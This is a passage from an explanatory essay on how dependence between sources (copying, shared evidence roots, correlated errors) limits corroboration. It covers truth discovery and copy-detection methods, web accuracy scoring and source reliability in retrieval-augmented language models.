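Coady extends his argument to rumours. People usually repeat a rumour only if they find it plausible, so he argues that each retelling filters out some false ones, and that a rumour generally deserves more belief as it spreads. In a review of Coady's later book, *What to Believe Now*, Alexandra (2014) accepts the argument about experts but rejects the one about rumours, because a group with false beliefs will find false rumours plausible if they fit those beliefs. The spread of such a rumour shows only what the group already thought.

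Alexandra mentions research in which workplace rumours tended to be accurate and became more accurate over time. The workers had a stake in the truth, several of them had relevant information, and they knew which colleagues to trust. Few of these conditions hold on the open web. An editor who prefers surprising stories might reprint 30% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones, so each reprint would halve the odds that the story is true.

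The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we should treat sources we know nothing about as independent until we have reason not to. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field very often take their views from a common third party even when they don't influence each other directly. For news articles, the evidence supports Goldman's view, because Metales and colleagues often found near-copies at other outlets.

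### Separate witnesses with the same error

Two good sources usually agree because both tend to be right. Barnett points out that if two students each answer 5/6 of the questions correctly, they must agree on at least 2/3 of them. Frequent agreement alone is therefore not a sign of copying, and a test for independence has to set aside agreement that arises because both sources are right.

Two sources are independent given the truth if learning that one reported a claim doesn't change the probability that the other will, both when the claim is true and when it is false. If they are independent in this way, we can multiply their likelihood ratios. For Barnett's two students, the second's agreement would then raise the odds from 5:1 to 25:1, and the probability from 0.83 to 0.96.

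Sources can fail this test without knowing of each other. Suppose two reporters separately check the town's only river gauge to see whether the water passed the five-metre mark. The gauge is right 80% of the time, and each reporter reads it correctly 95% of the time. If one reporter says the water passed the mark, the probability that it did is 0.77. If both say so, treating their reports as independent would give 0.92. The correct figure is 0.80, because the second report guards against a misreading but not against a faulty gauge. More reporters at the same gauge would never raise the probability above 0.80.

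Under Zhao and colleagues' test, the claim about the water level has one evidence root, the gauge's measurement. But separate roots do not guarantee independence. The two reporters who each walked through the town and mistook sheds for houses made separate observations, but once we know that the first was wrong, we should expect the second to be wrong too. A reward based on a perfect count of evidence roots would still credit their error twice.

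Barnett makes the point with a method for telling the sex of a chicken. Millions of people judge by the way the bird struts, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies the method. Even if each of them discovered it alone, their shared verdict on a particular chicken deserves a confidence of only 0.9, the same as one person's. Barnett uses the case against another philosopher, Jennifer Lackey, who had argued that there is no need for a special rule about dependence. In her view, a follower who uses his own judgement always adds some support, and one who merely parrots is too irrational to count as an equal of the person he follows. The chicken-sexers are all equally rational and none of them parrots anyone, yet their numbers add no support.

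Dependence can also make agreement more valuable. Suppose that Barnett's two students have different strengths, so that at least one of them is right on every question. Each is still right 5/6 of the time, but whenever they agree, their answer must be right. Real sources rarely complement each other this well, but the hospital's log and the journalist at its locked door do have different weaknesses. A clerk's typing error would not have affected what the journalist saw.

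The same difficulty arises in voting theory. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters decide independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* describes later theorems in which even very large groups remain fallible.

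Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's assumption requires the jurors' votes to have no common cause more recent than the facts of the case. The votes do have one, because every juror hears the same evidence. That evidence plays the same role as the river gauge, so if it is misleading, adding jurors does not help.

Treating the votes as independent given the evidence, instead of given the truth, could repair the independence assumption, but it breaks the assumption that each voter is right more than half the time. If the gauge is wrong, each reporter who reads it is right only 5% of the time. *Jury Theorems*, a 2016 review by Dietrich and Spiekermann, describes this as a fundamental tension between voters' independence and their competence.

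### The effective number of sources

For numerical claims, such as the count of damaged houses, we can express the loss from dependence as a number of sources. Suppose that n people estimate the figure with equal accuracy, so that their errors all have the same variance, σ². Let r be the average correlation between the errors of two people. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. The average of their estimates has an error variance of

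σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent estimates has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources, the number of independent ones that would be just as precise:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten sources with r = 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent sources. A hundred are worth 1.98, and no number of them is worth more than 2, because m cannot exceed 1/r. With r = 0.1, ten sources are worth 5.3. If the sources are pure copies, r is 1, and m is 1 however many there are.

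Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied a decision-maker who combines estimates from several dependent sources. They showed that such sources give the same information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly.

For yes-or-no claims, the effective number is only a rough guide. In the earlier example, where each later source copied the first with probability 0.5, the average correlation among three sources is 0.42 and their effective number is 1.6. Multiplying the odds by 4 for each effective source gives odds of about 9.7, close to the exact value of 9. With ten sources, the effective number is 2.7 and the same method gives odds of about 42, but the exact value is 154.

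The formula is more useful for deciding where to look next. When r is 0.5, an eleventh source of the same kind raises the effective number from 1.82 to 1.83. An estimate from someone equally accurate whose errors are unrelated, such as an insurer who inspects the houses, would raise it to 2.82 if the searcher weighted it correctly.

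## Can conflicting data reveal who copied whom?

The value of a second source depends on c, the chance that it copied the first. The reader of a single article can do little more than guess at c, but researchers who combine databases have more evidence. Two online bookshops may list authors for hundreds of the same books, and two flight trackers may give times for thousands of the same flights. When many sources answer the same questions and sometimes disagree, their disagreements are evidence about which sources are accurate and which copy.

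### Scoring sources and values together

Truth discovery methods estimate the true values and the accuracy of the sources together, from conflicting data. Each estimate depends on the other. We would trust a value more if accurate sources gave it, but to know which sources are accurate we need to know which values are true. Most methods get round this with a loop, which Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, set out in roughly these steps:

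1. Guess the true values, for example by majority vote.
2. Score each source by how often it gives those values.
3. Vote again, with more weight for the sources that scored well.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

The table shows an example from *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015). Five sources list where five database researchers work, and only Source 1 is right about all of them.

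| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
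| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

With only Sources 1, 2 and 3, a majority vote gives the correct employer for four of the researchers, but the sources give three different answers for Carey. The scores break this tie because Source 1 agrees with the majority on all four of the other researchers, Source 2 on three and Source 3 on two. Source 1's answer for Carey therefore gets the most weight, and it is correct. Bernstein's row doesn't help to rank the sources, since they all give the same answer.

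TruthFinder (Yin, Han and Yu, 2008) was one of the first methods to apply such a loop to conflicting websites. Waguih and Berti-Équille describe how it works in *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014). Each source has a trustworthiness T between 0 and 1, and the probability that a value is wrong is the product of 1 − T over all the sources that give it. If three sources with T = 0.8 agree, this probability is 0.2³, or 0.008. The program converts it into a confidence score for the value, and raises the score somewhat if other sources give similar values. Each source's new T is then the average confidence in its values.

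Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the sources make mistakes independently. TruthFinder accounts for copying only through a damping factor, a single constant that reduces confidence in every value, whether or not its sources are copies.

Dong and colleagues derive the weight of a vote from Bayes' rule. Suppose a question has one true answer and n possible false ones. A source with accuracy A gives the true answer with probability A. When it makes a mistake, it is equally likely to give any of the false answers, so it gives a particular one with probability (1 − A)/n. The first probability is nA/(1 − A) times the second. For independent sources these ratios multiply and their logarithms add, so each source's vote gets the weight

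ln(nA / (1 − A))

A yes-or-no claim has only one false answer, so n = 1, and a source that is right 80% of the time has a ratio of 4, as with the hospital closure. With ten possible false answers, the ratio is 40, because a mistaken source is unlikely to give this particular answer. In the example, Dong and colleagues assume five false answers and accuracies of 0.97, 0.6 and 0.4 for Sources 1, 2 and 3. This gives weights of 5.1, 2.0 and 1.2, and a 92% probability that Carey works at UC Irvine.

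### How copies win the vote

Sources 4 and 5 copied their data from Source 3, and Source 5 added an error about Stonebraker. If all five sources vote, Wisconsin beats Microsoft Research as DeWitt's affiliation by three votes to two. BEA and Washington also get three votes each. The majority is now wrong about three of the five researchers, although Sources 4 and 5 added no independent evidence.

Scoring the sources by how often they agree with the majority makes this worse. Sources 3 and 4 match the majority on all five researchers, and Source 5 matches it on four. Source 1, which is actually right about all five, scores only two, and Source 2 scores one. If the program weights the next vote by these scores, the copied errors win by a larger margin.

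The program therefore has to check for copying before it relies on the scores. Dong and colleagues do this from the first round, because a source with many copies can dominate the first vote. The program then treats that source's errors as true values, so the copies no longer appear to share any errors.

### Why shared errors point to copying

Since accurate sources often agree anyway, the test for copying asks how likely the second source was to give the same value on its own. Call this probability q, and let c be the share of its values that a copier takes from the other source. A copier gives the matching value with probability c + (1 − c)q, and an independent source gives it with probability q. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a match, for copying against independence:

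c/q + (1 − c)

Suppose both sources are right 80% of the time, each question has ten equally likely false answers, and a copier copies 80% of its values. An independent source would give the true value with probability 0.8, so a shared true value is 0.8/0.8 + 0.2 = 1.2 times as likely if one source copies the other. An independent source would give a particular false value with probability 0.2/10 = 0.02, so a shared false value is 0.8/0.02 + 0.2, or about 40, times as likely under copying. Disagreement is evidence against copying, because a copier can differ only on the 20% of values it finds for itself.

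| Values from the two sources | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies the other | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true value | 0.640 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| Same false value | 0.004 | 0.161 | 40 |
| Different values | 0.356 | 0.071 | 0.2 |

Suppose two bookshops both list 20 books, agree about 18 and differ about two. If all 18 shared author lists are correct, the odds in favour of copying rise by a factor of only 1.06 (1.2^18 × 0.2²), which is almost no evidence. If three of the 18 are wrong, the odds rise by a factor of about 40,000 (1.2^15 × 40.2³ × 0.2²). We would expect about three shared errors in 20 books if one shop copied from the other, but fewer than one in 200 books if the shops were independent.

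The affiliations show the same contrast on a smaller scale. Sources 1 and 2 share three true values and disagree twice. Starting from even odds, Dong and colleagues' equations give a probability of over 90% that they are independent. Sources 3 and 4 share two true values and three false ones, with no disagreements. If each source has an accuracy of 0.4 and each question has five possible false answers, this favours copying by about 1,600 to 1.

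These ratios hold only if mistakes are spread evenly over the false answers. If half of all mistakes about a question are the same mistake, an independent source gives that answer with probability 0.1, and a match on it favours copying by only 8 to 1. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the ratio falls to 4 to 1.

### Finding the copier and discounting its vote

To work out which source copied the other, Dong and colleagues compare the accuracy of the shared values with each source's overall accuracy. Suppose one flight tracker is right 60% of the time and another 90%, and they share ten values, of which six are true. We would expect this if the 90% tracker had copied from the 60% one. With the same n and c as before, the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of that direction.

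The rule can fail when there are few items. For example, sources 3 and 5 share one true value and three false ones, and their accuracies are 0.4 and 0.2. The equations give the wrong direction of copying a probability of 55%, against 45% for the right one. The method does not assign a direction when the two probabilities are this close.

The program then counts the votes for each value in order, with likely originals before their copiers. A source's vote counts for the probability that it found the value independently of the sources already counted. For one earlier source this is

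1 − c × (probability that one of the two copied the other)

If c is 0.8 and the probability of copying is 90%, the source keeps 0.28 of its vote. If there are several earlier sources, the program multiplies the fractions for each one. For simplicity, assume we are certain that Sources 3, 4 and 5 copy among themselves and that Sources 1 and 2 are independent. Source 3 then has a full vote, Source 4 has 0.2 and Source 5 has 0.04. For DeWitt, Wisconsin gets 1.24 votes and loses to Microsoft Research, which gets two.

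BEA still leads UC Irvine for Carey, by 1.24 votes to one, until the program also weights the votes by accuracy. UC Irvine then has 5.1 and BEA about 1.5. The full method therefore uses a longer loop, estimating the copying, then the true values, then the accuracies. The loop doesn't always settle, because a new estimate of the true values can reverse the apparent direction of copying. The program stops when it detects that its answers are going back and forth.

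Sources 4 and 5 also share errors with each other, although neither copied the other. Dong and colleagues count this as copying, because their definition covers sources that take the same data from a common third source. That definition is enough for the discount, which depends only on whether two votes have the same origin.

### Books, flights and share prices

Dong and colleagues tested the method on AbeBooks, a website where many bookshops list their stock. The data covered 877 shops and 1,263 computer-science books, with an average of 19 listings and four different author lists per book. The researchers took the correct authors from the covers of 100 randomly chosen books. A majority vote gave the right list for 71% of these books. Weighting the shops by accuracy raised this to 79%, and discounting copies without weighting raised it to 83%. Doing both gave 87%, and extra credit for similar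 lists brought it to 89%.

Of about 385,000 possible pairs of shops, 2,916 (less than 1%) had at least ten books in common. The program classified 508 of these pairs as probable copying. These 508 cases are estimates, because the book covers showed who wrote each book but not whether one shop had copied another. Some of the apparent copying may be coincidence, since most of the majority's mistakes were missing authors, and separate shops could easily leave out the same author.

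The most copied shops were large but not especially reliable. Ten shops each had more than ten probable copiers and listed an average of 460 books, compared with 28 for all shops. When only these ten voted, they got the authors right for 58% of the books.

A second test, in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015), used data from 55 websites with share prices and 38 with flight times. The researchers could identify some copying without statistics. Eleven of the share-price sites took their data from the same company, Financial Content, and two others had merged. On the flight sites, the signs included a partner's logo, another site's search form, and queries that the site passed on to someone else. In all, 13 share-price sites and 16 flight sites belonged to groups linked in these ways.

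The researchers checked the flight data against the airlines' own websites. They checked the share data against answers that were themselves decided by a vote among five popular financial sites. The table shows the percentage of items each method got right, using one day's data of each kind.

| Method | Share data | Flight data |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90.8 | 86.4 |
| Majority vote with one site from each known group | 92.3 | 92.7 |
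| TruthFinder | 91.1 | 79.3 |
| Accuracy-weighted vote | 89.9 | 86.8 |
| Accuracy and copying, both estimated | 89.2 | 94.3 |
| Accuracy and copying, both supplied | 95.8 | 96.0 |

Removing the known copiers helped much more with flights because the sites in the two largest groups were right only 71% and 53% of the time, and their errors won many of the votes. TruthFinder and several other methods that score sources by accuracy did worse than a majority vote on these data. Sites in the same group agreed with one another and so appeared accurate, which led these methods to give less weight to the sites with the true times. Detecting the copies corrected about half of the majority vote's errors.

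On the share data, the same detector made the results worse. Two sites might each round a trading volume of 7,528,396 to 8 million. The detector treated values very close to the truth as false, so it counted each shared rounded value as strong evidence of copying. It therefore inferred copying between many pairs of sites and discounted votes that should have counted.

The figures in the last row come from giving the method the known copying and each site's accuracy, measured against the answer key. They show what the method could achieve with good information it usually lacks.

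Li and colleagues also added the sites one at a time, beginning with those that supplied the most correct values. Most methods did best with the first five share-price sites or the first nine flight sites, then got worse as more were added. On the flight data, where low-quality copiers were added late, the copy-aware method's results stayed almost level.

### Shared mistakes without copying

The reporters who mistook sheds for houses made the same error without copying. Programs that extract facts from web pages can also make the same error independently of one another's output if they use similar rules. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (Pochampally, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which five such programs read Wikipedia's article on Barack Obama. Four of them output the garbled statement that he was "administered by" John G. Roberts. If we treat the programs as independent,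 the probability that the article states this is 62%. But three of the four use similar rules, and allowing for this lowers the probability to 37%.

Pochampally and colleagues measure how often a group of sources gives the same true statements and, separately, how often it gives the same false ones. Suppose each of three sources states 60% of the true facts and 20% of the false ones. The effect of their agreement on the odds of a statement depends on what they share:

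| How the three sources are related | Likelihood ratio when all three agree |
|---|---|
| Independent | 27 |
| Exact copies of one another | 3 |
| Same true statements, separate mistakes | 75 |
| Same mistakes, separate true statements | 1.1 |

A copy detector lowers the value of agreement whenever sources are related, even when they share truths but not mistakes and so deserve more credit than independent sources. On a version of the bookshop data, 97% of the book authors the detector accepted were correct, but it found only 82% of the correct ones because discounting copies also removed votes for true authors.

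The researchers compared their method with a version that assumes the sources are independent, using data from bookshops, restaurant guides and fact-extraction programs. Their method's F-measure, which combines the share of accepted statements that are true with the share of true statements accepted, was 5.2% higher on average. In the restaurant data, six of the seven sources tended to make the same mistakes. However, the researchers graded the method with the same answer key it used to calculate the relationships between sources, so the gain would probably be smaller on new data. The number of relationships also grows very quickly as sources are added. A full description of 20 sources needs about two million figures, so the researchers use approximations for larger groups.

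### Do the gains hold elsewhere?

Waguih and Berti-Équille compared 12 truth discovery methods on five real collections of data and 9,120 artificial ones. On the real data, the best method for each collection beat a majority vote by an average of only about three percentage points, and took about 18 seconds longer. They concluded that no method had a clear advantage after accounting for running time. This conclusion applied partly to Berti-Équille's own work, since she had helped to develop the copy-detection method.

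The results behind the average vary widely between data sets. For three of the real collections, the table gives the percentage of chosen values that were correct.

| Data | Majority vote | Accuracy only | Accuracy and copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight times | 82 | 79 | 91 |
| Weather forecasts | 63 | 64 | 52 |
| Biographies | 71 | 71 | Too large to run |

Copy detection helped again on the flight data, which came from the study by Li and colleagues. It made results worse on weather forecasts, which resemble one another because they describe the same weather. The biographies came from 771,132 sources, far too many for a method that has to compare every pair of sources.

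The artificial data included no deliberate copying, so they could not show how well the methods detect it, but they did reveal false alarms. In some of the collections, 80% of the sources were always wrong. Because each question had few possible answers, these sources often gave the same wrong answer by chance, and the copy-aware methods did very badly.

Later methods relax some of the original assumptions. PopAccu, for example, estimates from the data how common each false value is, instead of assuming that all false values are equally likely. In the tests by Li and colleagues, it got 92.5% of the flight items right without looking for copies, because it could treat a copied error as a popular one. Other researchers have moved from databases to facts that programs extract from ordinary web pages, as in Google's Knowledge-Based Trust. *VERA*, by Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues, presents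 a platform for checking claims on the web, but they still saw no single method that suited every case.

### Why one claim is rarely enough

Copy detection works best when two sources answer many of the same questions in a form a program can compare, and when some of their errors can be identified. Claims in a research report rarely meet these conditions.

In the flood example, a search agent has five pages that all report the same figure, 340 damaged houses, and it doesn't know whether the figure is true. With the same numbers as before (80% accuracy, ten false answers and a copying rate of 0.8), a single match between two pages favours copying by only 1.4 to 1. If the agent initially thought there was a 10% chance that one page had copied the other, it should now raise that to 14%.

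The agent could compare other details in the articles, such as the height of the river and the number of people in shelters. It would first have to decide whether "340 houses", "more than 300 homes" and "some 340 buildings" are the same value. If it treats them as different, it may miss a copy whose editor rounded the figure, but if it treats every rough match as a shared error, it repeats the mistake the detector made on the share data. Most details will be correct. Any competent reporter would get the date and the name of the river right, so q and the likelihood ratio are both close to 1 for such details.

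The agent also has no list of correct answers. The loop has to estimate which claims are wrong from the sources themselves, and it would find no errors if five pages all agreed.

An outlet's past articles could provide more data. But Metales and colleagues' sample alone contained 6,877 outlets, or more than 23 million pairs, and many of these outlets cover different towns and subjects. A long record would also give only the average rate of copying between two outlets. A newspaper that takes all its foreign news from an agency may still send its own reporter to a local flood. (Methods that match the text of articles avoid some of these problems, because they compare the wording of the two stories directly.)

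Occasionally a single detail is enough. Nobody would independently invent the nickname "Brazilian aardvark" for the coati, so q is close to zero and a match is very strong evidence of a common origin. A true detail can be equally strong evidence if it is hard to reproduce. Two reporters who count damaged houses separately may well get 338 and 343, so an exact match at 340 is suspicious even if the figure is right. But the agent has to know how likely a match would be without copying. If both reporters could have got 340 from the fire brigade, the match is little evidence that one copied the other.

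Copying is hardest to detect when the original is accurate, because there are few errors to share. A source that is right 80% of the time has only about a 1% chance of getting 20 items in a row right. For a source that is right 99% of the time, the chance is 82%, so someone copying 20 items from it would usually have no errors to repeat. Matching true values are also weak evidence of copying. If two sources are both 99% accurate, agreement on 100 true values in a row favours copying by only 2.2 to 1.

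Missing this kind of copying does limited harm if the program only has to choose the right value. Removing the known copiers from the stock data raised the majority's accuracy by just 1.5 percentage points. Missing it does more harm if the program must also estimate how likely that value is to be right. The eleven sites that used Financial Content's data were right about 92% of the time, but a program that counted them as independent would assign a probability of almost 100% to any value they shared.

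## Does scoring sources by their accuracy remove the problem?

A program that cannot find the copies might instead give more weight to pages from accurate sites. A claim would then need support from sites that are usually right, not just from many pages. But two sites can both be accurate because one copies the other.

### Trusting a page for its facts

Search engines have long judged pages partly by their links. PageRank, Google's best-known algorithm for this, gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it, which measures popularity more than accuracy. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) proposed scoring a page by the share of its factual claims that are correct, so a page with only three claims can score highly if all three are right.

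The Google researchers used programs called extractors to turn each page's text into triples of subject, predicate and object, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). The subject and predicate can be read as a question and the object as its answer. A truth discovery loop can then compare the answers from different pages and score each page by the average probability that its answers are correct.

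Extractors make far more mistakes than pages do. An extractor that treats "A, the president of B" as evidence that A is a citizen of B will make an error when B is a company. If the program counts this error against the page, an accurate page gets a low score.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the problem with eight pages and five extractors. Four pages give Obama's nationality as USA, two give it as Kenya, and two don't mention it. Together, the extractors report USA 12 times and Kenya 12 times. A method that treats each page-extractor pair as a separate source therefore finds equal support for both answers.

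The model first works out what each page states. Let R be the probability that an extractor reports a triple that is on the page, and Q the probability that it reports one that isn't. If an extractor reports a triple, the model adds ln(R/Q) to the evidence that the page states it. If not, the model adds ln((1 − R)/(1 − Q)), which is negative for any useful extractor. The best extractor in the example has R = 0.99 and Q = 0.01, so it adds or subtracts 4.6. The worst has R = Q = 0.17, so it has no effect.

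One weak extractor reports USA from a page that gives Kenya. Its report adds 0.4 to the score for USA, but the lack of a USA report from three better extractors subtracts 4.6, 0.7 and 4.5. The total of −9.4 corresponds to a probability close to zero that the page gives USA, so the program attributes the error to the extractor.

The program then combines the pages' answers in an accuracy-weighted vote, which still treats the pages as independent. If every page has an accuracy of 0.6 and there are ten possible false answers, each page multiplies the odds of its answer by 15 (10 × 0.6/0.4). With four pages for USA and two for Kenya, the probability of USA is 99.5%.

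### The test on two billion pages

The team ran the model on 2.8 billion triples, which 16 extractors had taken from more than two billion pages. Most pages offered little to judge, since 74% yielded fewer than five triples. The model found at least five correctly extracted triples on each of 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. Of these websites, 52% scored above 0.8.

In a random sample of 2,000 websites, the accuracy scores were almost unrelated to PageRank. Fourteen of 15 popular gossip sites were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy.

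The researchers also checked 100 random websites with accuracy scores above 0.9, reading ten triples from each. To pass, a site needed at least nine triples that were true, nine that the extractors had read correctly and nine on the site's main topic. The facts also had to be non-trivial, which ruled out a Hindi film site that mostly stated that its films were in Hindi. Eighty-five sites passed, and only 20 of those had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 15 sites that failed did so because of trivial facts, irrelevant topics or extraction errors, and none failed because of false facts.

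This is good evidence that a site with a high score has correct facts, even if few other sites link to it. It doesn't show how the site got those facts. Someone who confirms that ten of the site's triples are true still can't tell whether it did its own research or copied a better site.

Dong and colleagues knew about this gap, and Dong had earlier helped develop the copy-detection method for databases. They wrote that some websites scrape data from others, and that identifying those that do would require copy detection. In 2015 they considered applying such methods to billions of sources an open problem.

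### How copiers raise one another's scores

Most methods start by giving every source the same weight, as Li and colleagues explain in their survey, so the results may depend on what the majority of sources say. That works when most sources are good. But the survey mentions one task in which 62% of the true answers came from only one or two of 18 systems.

Suppose five websites answer the same ten questions about the flood. Sites A and B sent reporters, and each site gets nine answers right, but they make different mistakes. Site C gets six right, and sites D and E copy all of C's answers. Each question has ten possible false answers, and the program starts by assuming that every site has an accuracy of 0.8.

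On the four questions that C gets wrong, three sites give the same false answer and two give the true one. Each site multiplies the odds of its answer by 40 (10 × 0.8/0.2), so the program assigns the false answer a probability of 98%. It then uses that probability to score the sites.

| Site | True accuracy | Starting score | Score after one round | Score after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (own reporter) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
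| B (own reporter) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| D (copies C) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| E (copies C) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The three worst sites end up with perfect scores, and further rounds only make the program more certain.

Facts established independently of the sites can break this circularity. Suppose the fire brigade's log gives the answers to ten other questions, and the sites are as accurate on those as on the first ten. The program can now give A and B a score of 0.9 and the others 0.6. On each of the four disputed questions, the true answer gets a weight of 90² = 8,100 and the false one 15³ = 3,375, so the program chooses the true answer and gives it a probability of 71%.

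This works only if the program keeps the scores from the log. If it uses them as a starting point and resumes the loop, it gives the copied errors a 29% chance of being true. The scores of A and B then fall to 0.78, and those of the copiers rise to 0.72. In the next round, the false answers get a probability of 93%, because three sites now outweigh two slightly more accurate ones. If the program instead counted C, D and E as one source, the weights would be 8,100 and 15, and the true answer would have a probability of 99.7%.

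Dong and colleagues used Freebase, a large public database of facts, as their outside reference. They treated a triple as true if Freebase contained it, and as false if Freebase gave only other answers to the same question. When they set the initial scores from these labels instead of using default values, the program's score on a standard measure of how well it ranks true triples above false ones rose from 0.44 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect. They don't describe a separate set of facts for grading the results, so some of the gain may come from using the same labels both to set the initial scores and to grade the results.

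Freebase could settle only 26% of the triples, and a search agent's questions may well fall outside any such database. The database also has to be independent of the sources it grades. One that took its facts from Wikipedia could have confirmed the false claim that Alan MacMasters invented the toaster, and lowered the score of any site that disagreed.

### Copying an accurate site

Checking sources against known facts can correct accuracy scores that are too high because copiers agree with one another, but it won't lower the score of a copier that is accurate. Suppose a sixth site, F, republishes everything on site A. F is right 90% of the time, so it should get a score of 0.9.

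If only A answers a question, the program gives its answer a probability of 90%. When F repeats the answer, the program multiplies the odds again and reaches 99.9%, although nobody has gathered new evidence. If A and B disagree, their answers are equally probable until F repeats A's answer, which raises its probability to 99%. This happens even on the question that A gets wrong.

Checking each site's facts separately can establish how accurate the site is, but not whether it is independent of another site, which depends on how their errors are correlated. A program therefore has to estimate both accuracy and independence, even though copy detection works worst on sites like F.

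A corroboration reward that added up accuracy scores instead of counting pages would still treat copies as extra support. If the newspaper in the flood example and its four reprints all scored 0.9, the figure of 340 houses would earn 4.5 points. The hospital's closure, with two independent witnesses each scoring 0.9, would earn 1.8.

### Reliability scores for language models

Many language models now answer questions by retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant documents and the model writes an answer from them. The usual retrieval methods rank documents by relevance alone, so a false page can come first if it closely matches the question. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's ranking score by a reliability score for its source, which requires some way to obtain the reliability score.

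*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) estimates each source's reliability from its agreement with the others. A language model answers a set of test questions once for each source, using only that source's documents. A truth discovery loop starts with equal weights and rates each source by the share of its answers that match the weighted vote, leaving out questions the source cannot answer. The ratings then set the weights for the next round. To answer a new question, the program consults the four most reliable sources with relevant documents.

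In one experiment with nine sources, some were right 90% of the time and the others 10%. When seven of the nine were unreliable, a majority vote answered 33% of the questions correctly and the new method 56%. A version of the method given each source's true reliability did no better.

The loop can find two good sources among seven bad ones in this test because the researchers generated each source separately, and a source that was wrong picked one of nine false answers at random. If every source answers, the true answer gets 2.5 votes on average and each false answer only 0.7. But if the seven bad sources had copied one another, they would usually have cast seven votes for the same false answer, and the loop would have rated the two good sources as unreliable. The experiment shows that the method can handle many careless sources, but it did not include copying.

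Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on real claims by two politicians and posts by a news account on X. A language model used the top 20 Google News results for each claim to judge whether it was true. The estimated share of true claims was close to the share found by fact-checking: 18% against 17% for one politician, 54% against 61% for the other, and 66% against 74% for the news account. Fact-checkers had already examined the politicians' claims, so these had plenty of coverage, and several of the 20 results may have repeated the same fact-check. The researchers expect difficulties with specialised topics, which have fewer references to compare.

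Another option is to ask the language model which sites are authoritative. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested this on 10,000 web domains, using PageRank as the standard for authority. Given only the domain names, the best of five models produced rankings that had a correlation of 0.75 with PageRank. Adding text from the page usually made the rankings worse when a model compared several sites, perhaps because the style of the text influenced the rankings.

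They then tested the scores on 120 yes-or-no questions about subjects such as medicine and current affairs, each with ten documents from both high- and low-ranking sites. The five models answered 51–58% of the questions correctly without a filter, and 63–77% when given only the documents from the most authoritative sites. For three of the five models, the single top document worked at least as well as the top three or five. One well-chosen source can therefore be as useful as several, and a reward that counts pages would not account for this.

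These results seem to conflict with those of Dong and colleagues, who found almost no relation between PageRank and accuracy. But the models' scores only partly follow PageRank and may also reflect what the models have learned about a site's reputation. Yao and colleagues also used only 120 questions and chose subjects on which low-ranking sites often mislead. They acknowledge that a respected academic blog can have a lower PageRank than a mainstream news aggregator, even if the blog's writers know more about the subject. This matters for copying because aggregators republish other people's articles.

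### Grading every transmitter

An accuracy score for the last page to repeat a claim doesn't cover the people who passed the claim along earlier. Islamic scholars faced this problem with hadith, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did, which people passed on by word of mouth after his death in 632. They attached an isnad, the full chain of people who had transmitted the report, to each one and graded each person's honesty and precision.

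*Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) applies this method to AI systems that collect knowledge. The "narrators" are websites, scraping programs and particular versions of language models. Each has a grade for each subject, and a chain gets the grade of its weakest narrator. A chain with a missing step counts as weak, however good its other steps are. The system separately checks whether the claim contradicts what it already holds, since a good chain can carry a false claim.

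A second chain of narrators can raise a claim's grade only if it shares no narrator with the first. At least one of the supporting chains must also meet a minimum standard, so weak chains alone cannot produce a strong claim, however many there are. The narrators' grades measure accuracy, and comparing the chains tests independence separately. Under this rule, a site that scraped another would add no support if the records showed where its text came from.

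Raja tested the rule on three collections of text. In each, a program looked for pairs of matching sentences from different sources and checked whether the second chain raised the grade of the first.

| Texts compared | Matching pairs tested | Upgrades | Cases that should not lead to an upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductions of 12 articles, same wording | 136 | 68 | None tested |
| English and Simple English Wikipedia, similar meaning | 603 | 603 | 8 of 8 correctly refused |
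| Two physics textbooks, similar meaning | 104 | 104 | None tested |

Many of the 603 upgrades in the Wikipedia test may have rewarded copies, because editors often write Simple English articles by simplifying the English ones. Raja accepts this and treats the test as a check that the software works, not that the sources are independent. He considers the textbooks a stronger test because they have different authors and publishers, but he cautions that a 100% success rate means less when the test includes no cases the program should reject. He also had to artificially label some chains as weak because the underlying texts were good.

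None of the three tests measured whether the upgraded claims were more often true. The textbooks' authors wrote independently, but neither had to measure the speed of light to state it, so the two books may well share an evidence root.

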